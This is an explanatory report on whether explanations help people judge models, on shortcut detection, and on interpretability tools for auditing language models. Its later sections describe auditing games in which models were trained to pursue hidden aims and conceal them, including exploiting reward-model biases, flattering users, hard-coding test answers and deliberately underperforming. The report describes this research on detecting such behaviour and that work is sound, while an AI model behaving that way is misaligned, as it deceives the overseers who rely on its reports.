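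CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets, and raised this average from 51.1 to 94.5 percent on one set of artificial pictures. It made no difference on one version of the tissue data. The teacher in these experiments was another network trained on balanced data. A developer with a real shortcut problem would not have such data, so an expert would have to act as the teacher. Bender appears to have helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

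*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system for finding surface patterns that a text classifier may rely on. A language model proposes patterns from training examples, written as rules that a computer can check, and the system keeps those that are statistically associated with an answer. Another step rewrites sentences to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and measures whether the classifier's prediction changes.

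Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019, after training them to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The system found ten candidate patterns and confirmed that BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. One pattern paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. In the data, the odds of a contradiction were about ten times higher when this pattern appeared, so a reviewer who had looked only at the data would have wrongly concluded that the models relied on it.

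Retraining with the confirmed patterns raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0 percent, on a test designed to expose reliance on overlapping words. BERT's accuracy at recognising toxic comments also rose, from 59.0 to 71.8 percent for the worst-off group, without anyone labelling which groups the comments mentioned. UNMASK can find shortcuts that no person has suspected, but only those that fit a true-or-false rule about the text, so it would miss a shortcut based on topic or style. Its strongest evidence also comes from changing inputs and observing outputs, as in a stress test, rather than from an explanation of why the model produced them.

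Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, used Shapley values to look for shortcuts in a hospital model. The model used doctors' notes from the day of spine surgery to predict whether the patient would go home the next day. The data covered 1,956 hospital stays, 438 of which ended the next day. Some notes contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow", and words such as "discharge" and "dc" had high Shapley values. The researchers masked these words in the training notes and retrained the model.

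The new model had an AUC of 0.85, down from 0.88, and caught 57 percent of next-day discharges, down from 68 percent. Its probabilities were more accurate, with the average squared error falling from 0.093 to 0.071. Cho and colleagues did not try masking random words, so the improvement may not have depended on which words SHAP picked. They also masked only words on a list of discharge terms they had drawn up beforehand, so they could use the audit to confirm suspicions they already had but not to act on new ones.

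Whether "home tomorrow" is a shortcut depends on the use, as with the asthma pattern. A manager forecasting free beds can rely on a doctor's plan, but if a doctor used the model to decide who is ready to leave, its prediction would partly repeat the doctor's own decision. For either use, the hospital had a simpler alternative in a model that used coded records instead of notes and reached an AUC of 0.95, with an average squared error of 0.042.

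## Whether people judge models better with explanations

An explanation helps a reviewer only if they draw the right conclusion from it. Researchers have tested whether people do this by showing them a model's output with and without an explanation and comparing how well they judged the output. The improvement from the explanation is called its uplift.

### Three tasks

Studies of explanations often mix three different judgements.

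- **Is this output right?** A doctor sees an X-ray and the model's answer, "pneumonia", and has to decide whether this patient has pneumonia.
- **How far should I rely on this model?** Over many cases, the doctor has to decide how much weight to give the model's answers, and when to overrule them.
- **Does this model suit the job?** A hospital has to decide whether to use the model at all, and what to repair first.

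Someone can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. The invented Model B, which diagnosed lung disease from a hospital tag, was right 95 percent of the time at the first two hospitals. A doctor there who accepted all its answers would rarely be wrong about a patient, but a manager who approved it for the third hospital because of that record would be making a serious mistake. A doctor can also correct a wrong answer by looking closely at the X-ray, without learning why the model gave it.

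Most experiments give people the first task, and some also measure the second. Few include the third, although it is the one that concerns whether a model fits the problem.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the first task on 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Their accuracy was 73.0 percent on two cases without AI. They then judged six cases with a model's predictions, three standard and three deliberately biased. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions. The table gives the change in accuracy from 73.0 percent,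 in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases, in which the model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The heatmaps accurately showed what the model relied on, but those features were not plausible evidence of pneumonia. A doctor should therefore have seen reason to distrust the model, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

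The heatmaps reduced the harm by about 2.3 points, which chance could easily explain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heatmaps might have offset more than half of the harm or added to it. This is good evidence that heatmaps are not a dependable safeguard, but it doesn't show that they have no effect.

The study measured diagnoses, so we can't tell from it whether the clinicians would have approved the biased model for use in their hospital. Someone making that decision could have compared the model's false alarms for patients over and under 80 without a heatmap.

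### Seeing the formula

A readable model might help people more than a heatmap, because they can see the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether readable models help in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, some participants used a version with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) and others used one with eight. The two versions made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so differences in people's estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

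People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but in the second task, reliance, they did not make better use of the model. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model as a black box. On average, participants would have done better to copy the model than to adjust its predictions.

The researchers used the model's weight of $350,000 per bathroom to test whether people could catch a large error. The model valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who did not. For another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model gave more accurate estimates than people who had one.

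Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the weights gave them too much to take in. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights did no worse than the others. This could be because they had already looked carefully at each apartment, or because they stuck to their first estimates. In the fourth experiment, which is more direct, people who saw the weights again did worse, but there was no significant difference when a message told them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

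Information overload could explain these results, though the researchers inferred it from people's estimates and did not measure attention. The remedy also requires someone to know which cases are unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to flag them.

### Neurosurgeons and heatmaps

The apartment study tested laypeople, whereas Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, for *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma or a lower-grade glioma. They could change their decision after seeing the model's answer, and again after seeing a heatmap. The researchers had compared 16 heatmap methods and chosen the one that best reflected how the model reached its decisions.

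People's average accuracy was 82.5 percent without AI, 87.7 percent with the model's answer, and 88.5 percent with both the answer and the heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 88.0 percent.

The heatmaps did little to help doctors catch the model's mistakes. The model was wrong in 89 of the 759 decisions. On their own, the doctors got 50 of those 89 right. After seeing the model's answer they got 42 right, eight fewer, and after seeing the heatmap, 43. Jin and colleagues say this is because a heatmap marks a region of the scan but doesn't show which clinical feature there counted towards the answer, so a doctor has little basis for disputing it.

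The doctors also rated how much they trusted the model and how willing they were to use it in routine practice, which is closer to the second and third tasks. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust rose from 5.3 to 6.7 after they saw the model's test results, and was 6.6 after they used its answers and heatmaps on the 25 scans. Average willingness rose from 4.1 to 5.1 and then fell to 4.6, but the fall was not significant. The doctors may have been right not to change their minds after using the model, since it did about as well on those scans as its test results suggested. But they rated only one model, so we cannot tell whether heatmaps would have led them to rate a bad one lower.

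### Reasons in words

Language models can give medical reasons that a doctor can check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested three formats of AI advice on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others had advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, a much weaker model than those available at the end of 2026. The advice was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

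| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points |

The step-by-step argument also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points, the best evidence here that an explanation can help with the first task. Part of that lead may be due to better answers, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right in this format and 15 with the single diagnosis. The format still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for which answers and explanations were correct. It had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, but that analysis left out cases where the advice could have made the most difference.

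Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice and correct a model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 80.0 percent of the time with the list, 30.6 percent with the single diagnosis and 30.4 percent with the step-by-step argument. The errors fell on different cases in each format, so the comparison is rough, but the argument seems to have been much safer than the list and no safer than the single diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists adopted it 90.8 percent of the time if the argument was sound and 94.0 percent if it was faulty, which does not suggest that they were checking the reasoning closely.

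The experiment provides little evidence about the third task. An unfaithful argument can still help a radiologist decide about one patient, but it would be a poor basis for judging the model.

### Fifty-one studies of medical imaging

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 reported that explanations increased it. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 reported a benefit.

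However, more trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it. The total for decisions is also too favourable, because it includes the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent as a success, although nearly all of that rise came from seeing the model's answers rather than its explanations. Many of the studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers considered only eight to have a low risk of bias.

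Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the two successful studies, doctors saw similar past cases, and in the other, they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. Neither relied on heatmaps. Both designs make people compare alternatives, which may be why they worked, but the studies had only 16 and 10 participants.

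### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following a model's output when it is wrong. It can be severe even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

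In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help radiologists avoid following wrong AI suggestions. They collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists, with some suggestions deliberately wrong. Radiologists tended to follow both right and wrong suggestions, whether they saw no explanation, a heatmap, or a heatmap with numerical details of the case. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, so the study tests how people respond to such displays, not how well a real explanation method works.

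People may also give explanations little attention when they most need them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tracked the eyes of 19 intensive-care doctors as they treated a mannequin. The doctors looked more at unsafe AI advice than at safe advice, but almost all the extra looks went to the recommendation rather than the four explanations beside it. The sample was too small to rule out a difference in how much they looked at the explanations. The doctors' usefulness ratings for each explanation did not match how much they had looked at it, which is a reason to be wary of studies that only ask people whether explanations help.

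### Would a trained reviewer do better?

The people in these experiments were users diagnosing a patient or pricing an apartment. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a model has more time, can compare many explanations, and may have learned what shortcuts look like. Users' poor results on single cases don't show that a reviewer would fail.

Seeing explanations for many cases should help people detect a fault if the fault changes the explanations often enough. Suppose a shortcut produces an odd heatmap for 10 percent of X-rays. A reviewer has a 27 percent chance of seeing an odd heatmap among three, and a more than 99 percent chance among 50. But sound models can produce odd heatmaps too. If a sound model does so for 8 percent of X-rays, a reviewer who looks at 50 of its heatmaps has a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one odd one. The reviewer would have to compare the two models' rates,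 and reliably distinguishing 10 percent from 8 percent takes well over a thousand heatmaps. If the shortcut made 60 percent of heatmaps odd, 20 heatmaps would be plenty.

Some evidence suggests that training and time reduce over-reliance. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted wrong suggestions better than less experienced ones, though they still got most of those cases wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with 20 radiology residents, a higher level of training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90 percent. The authors want this figure confirmed in a larger group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites research in which people deferred more to AI when its output was harder to check, so a reviewer with the time and means to check might defer less.

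This evidence concerns single outputs, and it measures medical experience more than practice in examining models. Trials have begun to recruit doctors with AI training, but the 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) each judged six individual cases. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust a model.

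The best evidence that trained reviewers can use explanations to find a model's faults comes from researchers' own work. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their model's weights to find apartments it would misprice. They saw that it would add $350,000 per bathroom however few bedrooms there were, and they write that this would have been harder to see with a black box. They were able to predict an error from the same weights that distracted their participants from it. The pneumonia team found the asthma rule in a similar way. In both cases, experts were looking for faults in a readable model. Neither case had a comparison group, and neither shows that experts can find faults using heatmaps of a large network.

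In the study of planted shortcuts, 200 participants did the third task, but many were not specialists. A better test would have trained reviewers examine several models, some with hidden faults, and decide which they would approve. All the reviewers would have the same amount of time and the same test data, but only some would have explanations. Without a group that had no explanations, researchers could credit explanations with revealing faults that reviewers would have found by testing. Researchers have run contests of roughly this kind on language models, partly with automated auditors in place of people.

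## Inspecting the internals of large language models

A contest of this kind needs a model with a fault that its makers know about but its reviewers don't. What counts as a fault is less obvious in a language model, because the model has no single task.

### Fit without a single task

The developer of a large language model can't state its purpose in one sentence, as a hospital can for its pneumonia model. People use the same parameters to draft letters, write code and ask for medical advice, and they keep finding uses that the developer hadn't thought of. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and the developer can measure how well it predicts text held out from training. But few people want a chatbot to continue a random web page, so this test doesn't directly measure how well the model does what they use it for.

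A company that uses the model for one job, such as sorting complaints, can still define the target, collect typical complaints and count the errors. The developer faces most of the difficulty because it releases the model for every job at once.

Even for a single task, the standard can be unclear. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish needs a gender for the doctor and the English sentence doesn't supply one, so "el doctor" is acceptable. Scoring it as correct does not reveal whether the model used the masculine as a grammatical default or because it associates doctors with men. A model may also have faults that nobody has thought to test for.

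Developers therefore often look for bad fit instead, meaning behaviour that would be unwelcome in almost any use, such as inventing citations or agreeing with users who are wrong. They call this search an audit. An auditor can question the model, as a user would, or inspect its internals.

### Probes

Inspecting a large language model usually means examining its activations, the long lists of numbers it produces between reading a prompt and writing a reply. Each layer produces one list for each token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, compares activations to activity in a brain and says they are about as hard to decode. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's computations from its parameters and activations.

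The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that someone trains on activations. To find out whether a model registers the gender of the person in a biography, a researcher could:

1. run the model on 1,000 biographies with known genders;
2. record the activation at one layer for each biography;
3. fit a linear formula that predicts gender from 800 of the activations;
4. test the formula on the other 200.

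If each activation had only two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂, the formula might be 2*h*₁ − *h*₂, with a positive result meaning "woman". An activation of (0.9, 0.3) gives 1.5, so the probe outputs "woman", and (0.2, 0.8) gives −0.4, so it outputs "man". The concept tests for image classifiers start the same way.

A probe that classifies 95 percent of the held-out biographies correctly shows that the layer contains information about gender, but later layers may not use that information. As with the concept tests, someone also has to think of the concept before training a probe for it.

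### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break activations into recurring parts without being given labels. It writes each activation *x* as a sum:

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + ε

Each *v* is a direction representing one feature, each *f* is the strength of that feature in this activation, *b* is a constant, and ε is the remaining error. Training keeps ε small while penalising the features' total strength, so that only a few are active at once.

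The penalty matters because the three colours packed into two neurons can produce the same activation in different combinations. For example, (1/2, √3/2) equals one unit of red plus one of green, but it also equals two units of red, two of green and one of blue. The strengths add up to 2 in the first combination and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the first, which has fewer colours.

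A person or another language model labels each of the autoencoder's features by reading the passages in which the feature is most active. A label might be "words about hunger". To check whether the model uses a feature, a researcher sets the feature's strength to zero and measures how the output changes. Doing this for every feature is slow, so researchers often estimate the change from gradients. If the score for an answer rises by 0.5 per unit of the feature's strength, and the strength is 3, setting the strength to zero should lower the score by about 1.5.

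### Turning activations into sentences

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what language a text is in (*Activation Oracles*, 2025).

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in ordinary text without being asked questions about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs describing it. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions, and adjusts the second to reconstruct activations more accurately from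 the descriptions. Both copies are first trained on summaries of text, because otherwise the descriptions are nonsense.

The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the second copy does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is always exactly right. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can help to reproduce an activation without being true. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They could check claims about the text against the text, but they had no such check for claims about what the model was doing with it.

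### Removing a gender shortcut

The best case for reading features comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024). They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could label every training example correctly using gender alone.

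The researchers identified 67 autoencoder features that affected the classifier's answers and read the passages in which each was active. They set to zero the 55 features they judged irrelevant to the job, including some that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often its answers matched the person's gender, where 50 percent means the answers did not depend on gender.

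| Classifier | Correct profession | Match with gender | Worst group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Marks and colleagues repaired a classifier without using balanced data, and it performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. They could not do the same with individual neurons because they could make sense of almost none of them. To check their judgement, they also used the balanced data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender. Removing those features gave the same overall accuracy as removing the ones they had chosen by judgement, 88.5 percent.

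Ordinary held-out accuracy could not have guided this repair, but a simple stress test using a few biographies of male nurses would have found the fault. The researchers chose the data because of its gender problem. Their method does not require anyone to know the shortcut beforehand, but the experiment did not test it with people who did not know what to look for.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Removing features again nearly eliminated the dependence on gender, but the classifiers then got only 72.8 and 77.1 percent of professions right. Retraining raised this to 94.2 and 96.0 percent. The original classifiers had probably learned little about the professions themselves, so they had little other information to use once gender was removed.

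Yin and colleagues also tried sparse probes, a simpler method that relies on a small number of features. On Pythia-70M, reading and removing features, followed by retraining, beat the probes by 9.1 percentage points. Reading features still worked on the larger models, but the lead fell to 3.7 points on the 2B model and 1.0 on the 9B model.

### An auditing game

In the gender experiment, the people reading the features had also set up the fault. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a different group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

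Samuel Marks and a different group of colleagues ran such a game in 2025. Their model's hidden aim was to get high scores from reward models, which are programs that rate a language model's answers during training. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal its reason for doing so.

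Four teams investigated the model, and three found its hidden aim. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The three teams' success may therefore not be due to inspecting the weights. A team that finds a document about reward-model biases in the training data has learned a lot about the model without understanding any of its activations.

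Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents repeat the audit with different combinations of tools. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the hidden aim without seeing any training data. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, got one with unnecessary chocolate, and read descriptions of the model's activations, which mentioned known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the idea that connected the biases.

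Agents also did very well when they could search only the text from the first stage of training. They often found the fictional study almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder gave them no further benefit. The autoencoder's output also depended on which layer the researchers applied it to. At a later layer, its descriptions often mentioned particular biases but never reward models.

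Other groups have since reported successes with planted behaviour. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after its final training. On the model from the 2025 game, the tokens that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the 52 biases. With Spanish text, colour words stood out, which matches a bias the researchers had held back for testing. The method is close to ordinary testing because it uses a model's output scores rather than its inner layers, but an auditor needs the earlier version of the model.

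*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of two models trained to promote a fictional dessert, Lunaria Mousse, among other planted aims. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the part of the activations that features from a set of reference models could not explain. A feature for the planted aim ranked first in all six runs. However, the researchers ranked features by comparing transcripts that displayed the aim with transcripts that did not. An auditor who already has transcripts promoting the dessert can discover the promotion by reading them.

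### Fifty-six models with planted behaviour

A game with one model cannot show how often a tool works. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russian interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They used different training methods to produce the four models for each behaviour, and trained all 56 not to admit their behaviour.

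The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run it investigated one model and submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers gave the agent one additional tool at a time and did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone and in 58.0 percent with its best tool. That tool used only the audited model's inputs and outputs. A second language model wrote many varied openings, the audited model continued them, and the agent read the results. The next two best tools, at 53.2 and 51.6 percent, also worked from inputs and outputs.

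Tools that used the models' internals helped most on one group of 14 models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Success on this group averaged 46.9 percent across five such tools, compared with 40.2 percent for chat alone. Two of the five tools altered the activations instead of just reading them. One of those two, meant to make the model more honest, scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools averaged about 51 percent. The tools made little difference on a second group of models, and lowered success on the remaining two groups by an average of 3.5 and 3.8 points.

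In some cases a tool did help the agent find the right topic. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy and succeed in 8 runs. An activation oracle raised this to 14, and two tools that used only inputs and outputs reached 15.

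In other cases the agent had the evidence but did not use it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They found that agents also neglected useful tools or followed false leads from noisy ones.

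A better auditor might do more with the same evidence, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was small even when the study appeared. The comparison is still fair in one respect, because the same agent used every tool. Internal tools may also matter more when no prompt can reveal a behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game, in which human teams without access to the internals failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

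### Behaviour that nobody planted

Behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a model may be unusually easy to find by reading the model's activations. If they train a model to promote a dessert, the dessert can appear in its activations even when the prompt has nothing to do with food, so an auditor can look for ideas that are out of place. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools for inspecting model internals on mistakes and oddities that models produced without such training.

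In one example, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing this function:

Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min

With the parameter *max* set to 10 and *min* set to 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it was wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters to *a* and *b* and changed nothing else, only 1 of 30 answers was wrong, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

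Karvonen and colleagues generated thousands of such experiments automatically. They gave another model, the predictor, a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to substantially alter the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools to read Gemma's activations. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 proposed changes. Half of these changes, or slightly more, had a substantial effect.

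| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's performance, and two made it considerably worse. More tool calls and better instructions did not help. All four authors had worked on at least one of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

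The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural language autoencoder, Claude was more likely to answer that a change would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent for changes that had no effect, but fell from 73 to 63 percent for those that did. In one case, Gemma had to name a channel on the streaming site Twitch and chose "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, of whom xqc is one, and an earlier version of the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not affect Gemma's answer.

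The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Of the 479 changes that altered the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three.

This experiment was narrower than its result might suggest. It excluded tools that alter activations, because using them comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to forecast. It also covered only behaviour that a change to the prompt could explain, which anyone with access to the model can check by making the change. Internal tools would be most valuable where no such check exists, such as finding out whether a model recognised a safety test without mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on questions with known answers is a bad sign for these harder questions, which seems right, though it is not conclusive.

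### Use in companies

Companies already use some of these tools. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors investigated why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of the activations repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker, well before the reply began. The auditors suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the training data.

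The tool led auditors to a real fault in this case, but it may not have been necessary. Karvonen and colleagues described the language switching to two older Claude models, without mentioning the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. One model included the right cause among its first three hypotheses in all 10 attempts, and the other did so in 6 of 10. Auditors might have saved time by asking a model for guesses first and using the tool to choose between them, although the tools did not make it easier to choose between hypotheses in the prediction experiment.

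Banks have another reason to be interested, since they may have to explain their models to regulators. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan, 2024) examines how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, distributed its attention over the words of a prompt about possible violations of fair-lending law. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Tatsat and Shater (2025) of Barclays, proposes using mechanistic interpretability in finance, where language models are used for tasks such as sentiment analysis and compliance. By October 2026 the two had a method for monitoring AI systems this way, which they discussed in the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, presented by Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026). A bank deciding whether to adopt such a method would want a comparison like the one in AuditBench, with the same reviewers working with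 and without the method.

### Three standards for interpretation

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation could be a form of evaluation in its own right, if its claims met three standards.

- A falsifiable claim is one that a test could prove wrong. "This feature carries gender, and removing it will stop the classifier from using gender" is falsifiable. A picture that merely gives a feeling for how the model works is not.
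- A reproducible claim holds up across repeated analyses and different inputs. Suppose that every doctor in a dataset is a man and one neuron responds to all of them. The neuron might represent doctors or men, and only sentences from outside the dataset can settle which.
- A predictive claim says what the model will do with inputs that nobody has tried yet.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards of being reproducible, falsifiable and predictive. Probes do best, with ratings of reproducible, possibly falsifiable and possibly predictive. Sparse autoencoders are possibly falsifiable and predictive but not reproducible, partly because their features depend on the text used to train them. In one study they cite, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Attention patterns, which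 Golgoon and colleagues used, meet none of the standards. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the experiments allow a rough check.

Marks and colleagues made a falsifiable claim about the gender classifier, and it correctly predicted how the classifier would treat male nurses and female professors, two groups absent from its training data. The reduced dependence on gender was also reproduced in two larger models, but the high accuracy without retraining was not. The explanation for the Russian replies was falsifiable too, because it implied that certain training examples existed, which the auditors could have searched for and failed to find.

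The AuditBench results do worse on reproducibility, since tools that helped with models trained one way had no effect or did harm with others. An auditor of a new model does not know which group it resembles. Karvonen and colleagues tested prediction directly and found that the tools added nothing to what a capable reader could get from the transcript. Falsifiability was also part of the problem in that test. A description that mentions famous streamers doesn't explain why the model wrote "xqc", so no experiment can prove it wrong, and the predictor has to supply the missing explanation. Researchers can avoid this by stating in advance exactly what a reading of the model implies about its outputs, as a proof from the weights must do.

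## How much accuracy can be established by inspection alone

Ordinary testing requires no understanding of a model and still comes with a mathematical guarantee, so it is the baseline for any attempt to establish a model's accuracy by reading its weights.

### What a test guarantees

Suppose a model is right on a share *p* of all the cases from some source. A tester who does not know *p* draws *n* cases at random and finds that the model is right on a share *p̂* of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two shares differ by ε or more:

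P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2*n*). For 1,000 cases this is 0.043, so the measured accuracy is within 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95 percent confidence. For 200 X-rays the margin is 9.6 points, and halving a margin takes four times as many cases. The formula does not depend on the model, so it applies equally to a single if-then rule and a network with a trillion parameters.

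Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, so it gives wider margins than the approximations researchers normally use. For 300 test images, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a margin of 5.6 points, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 7.8.

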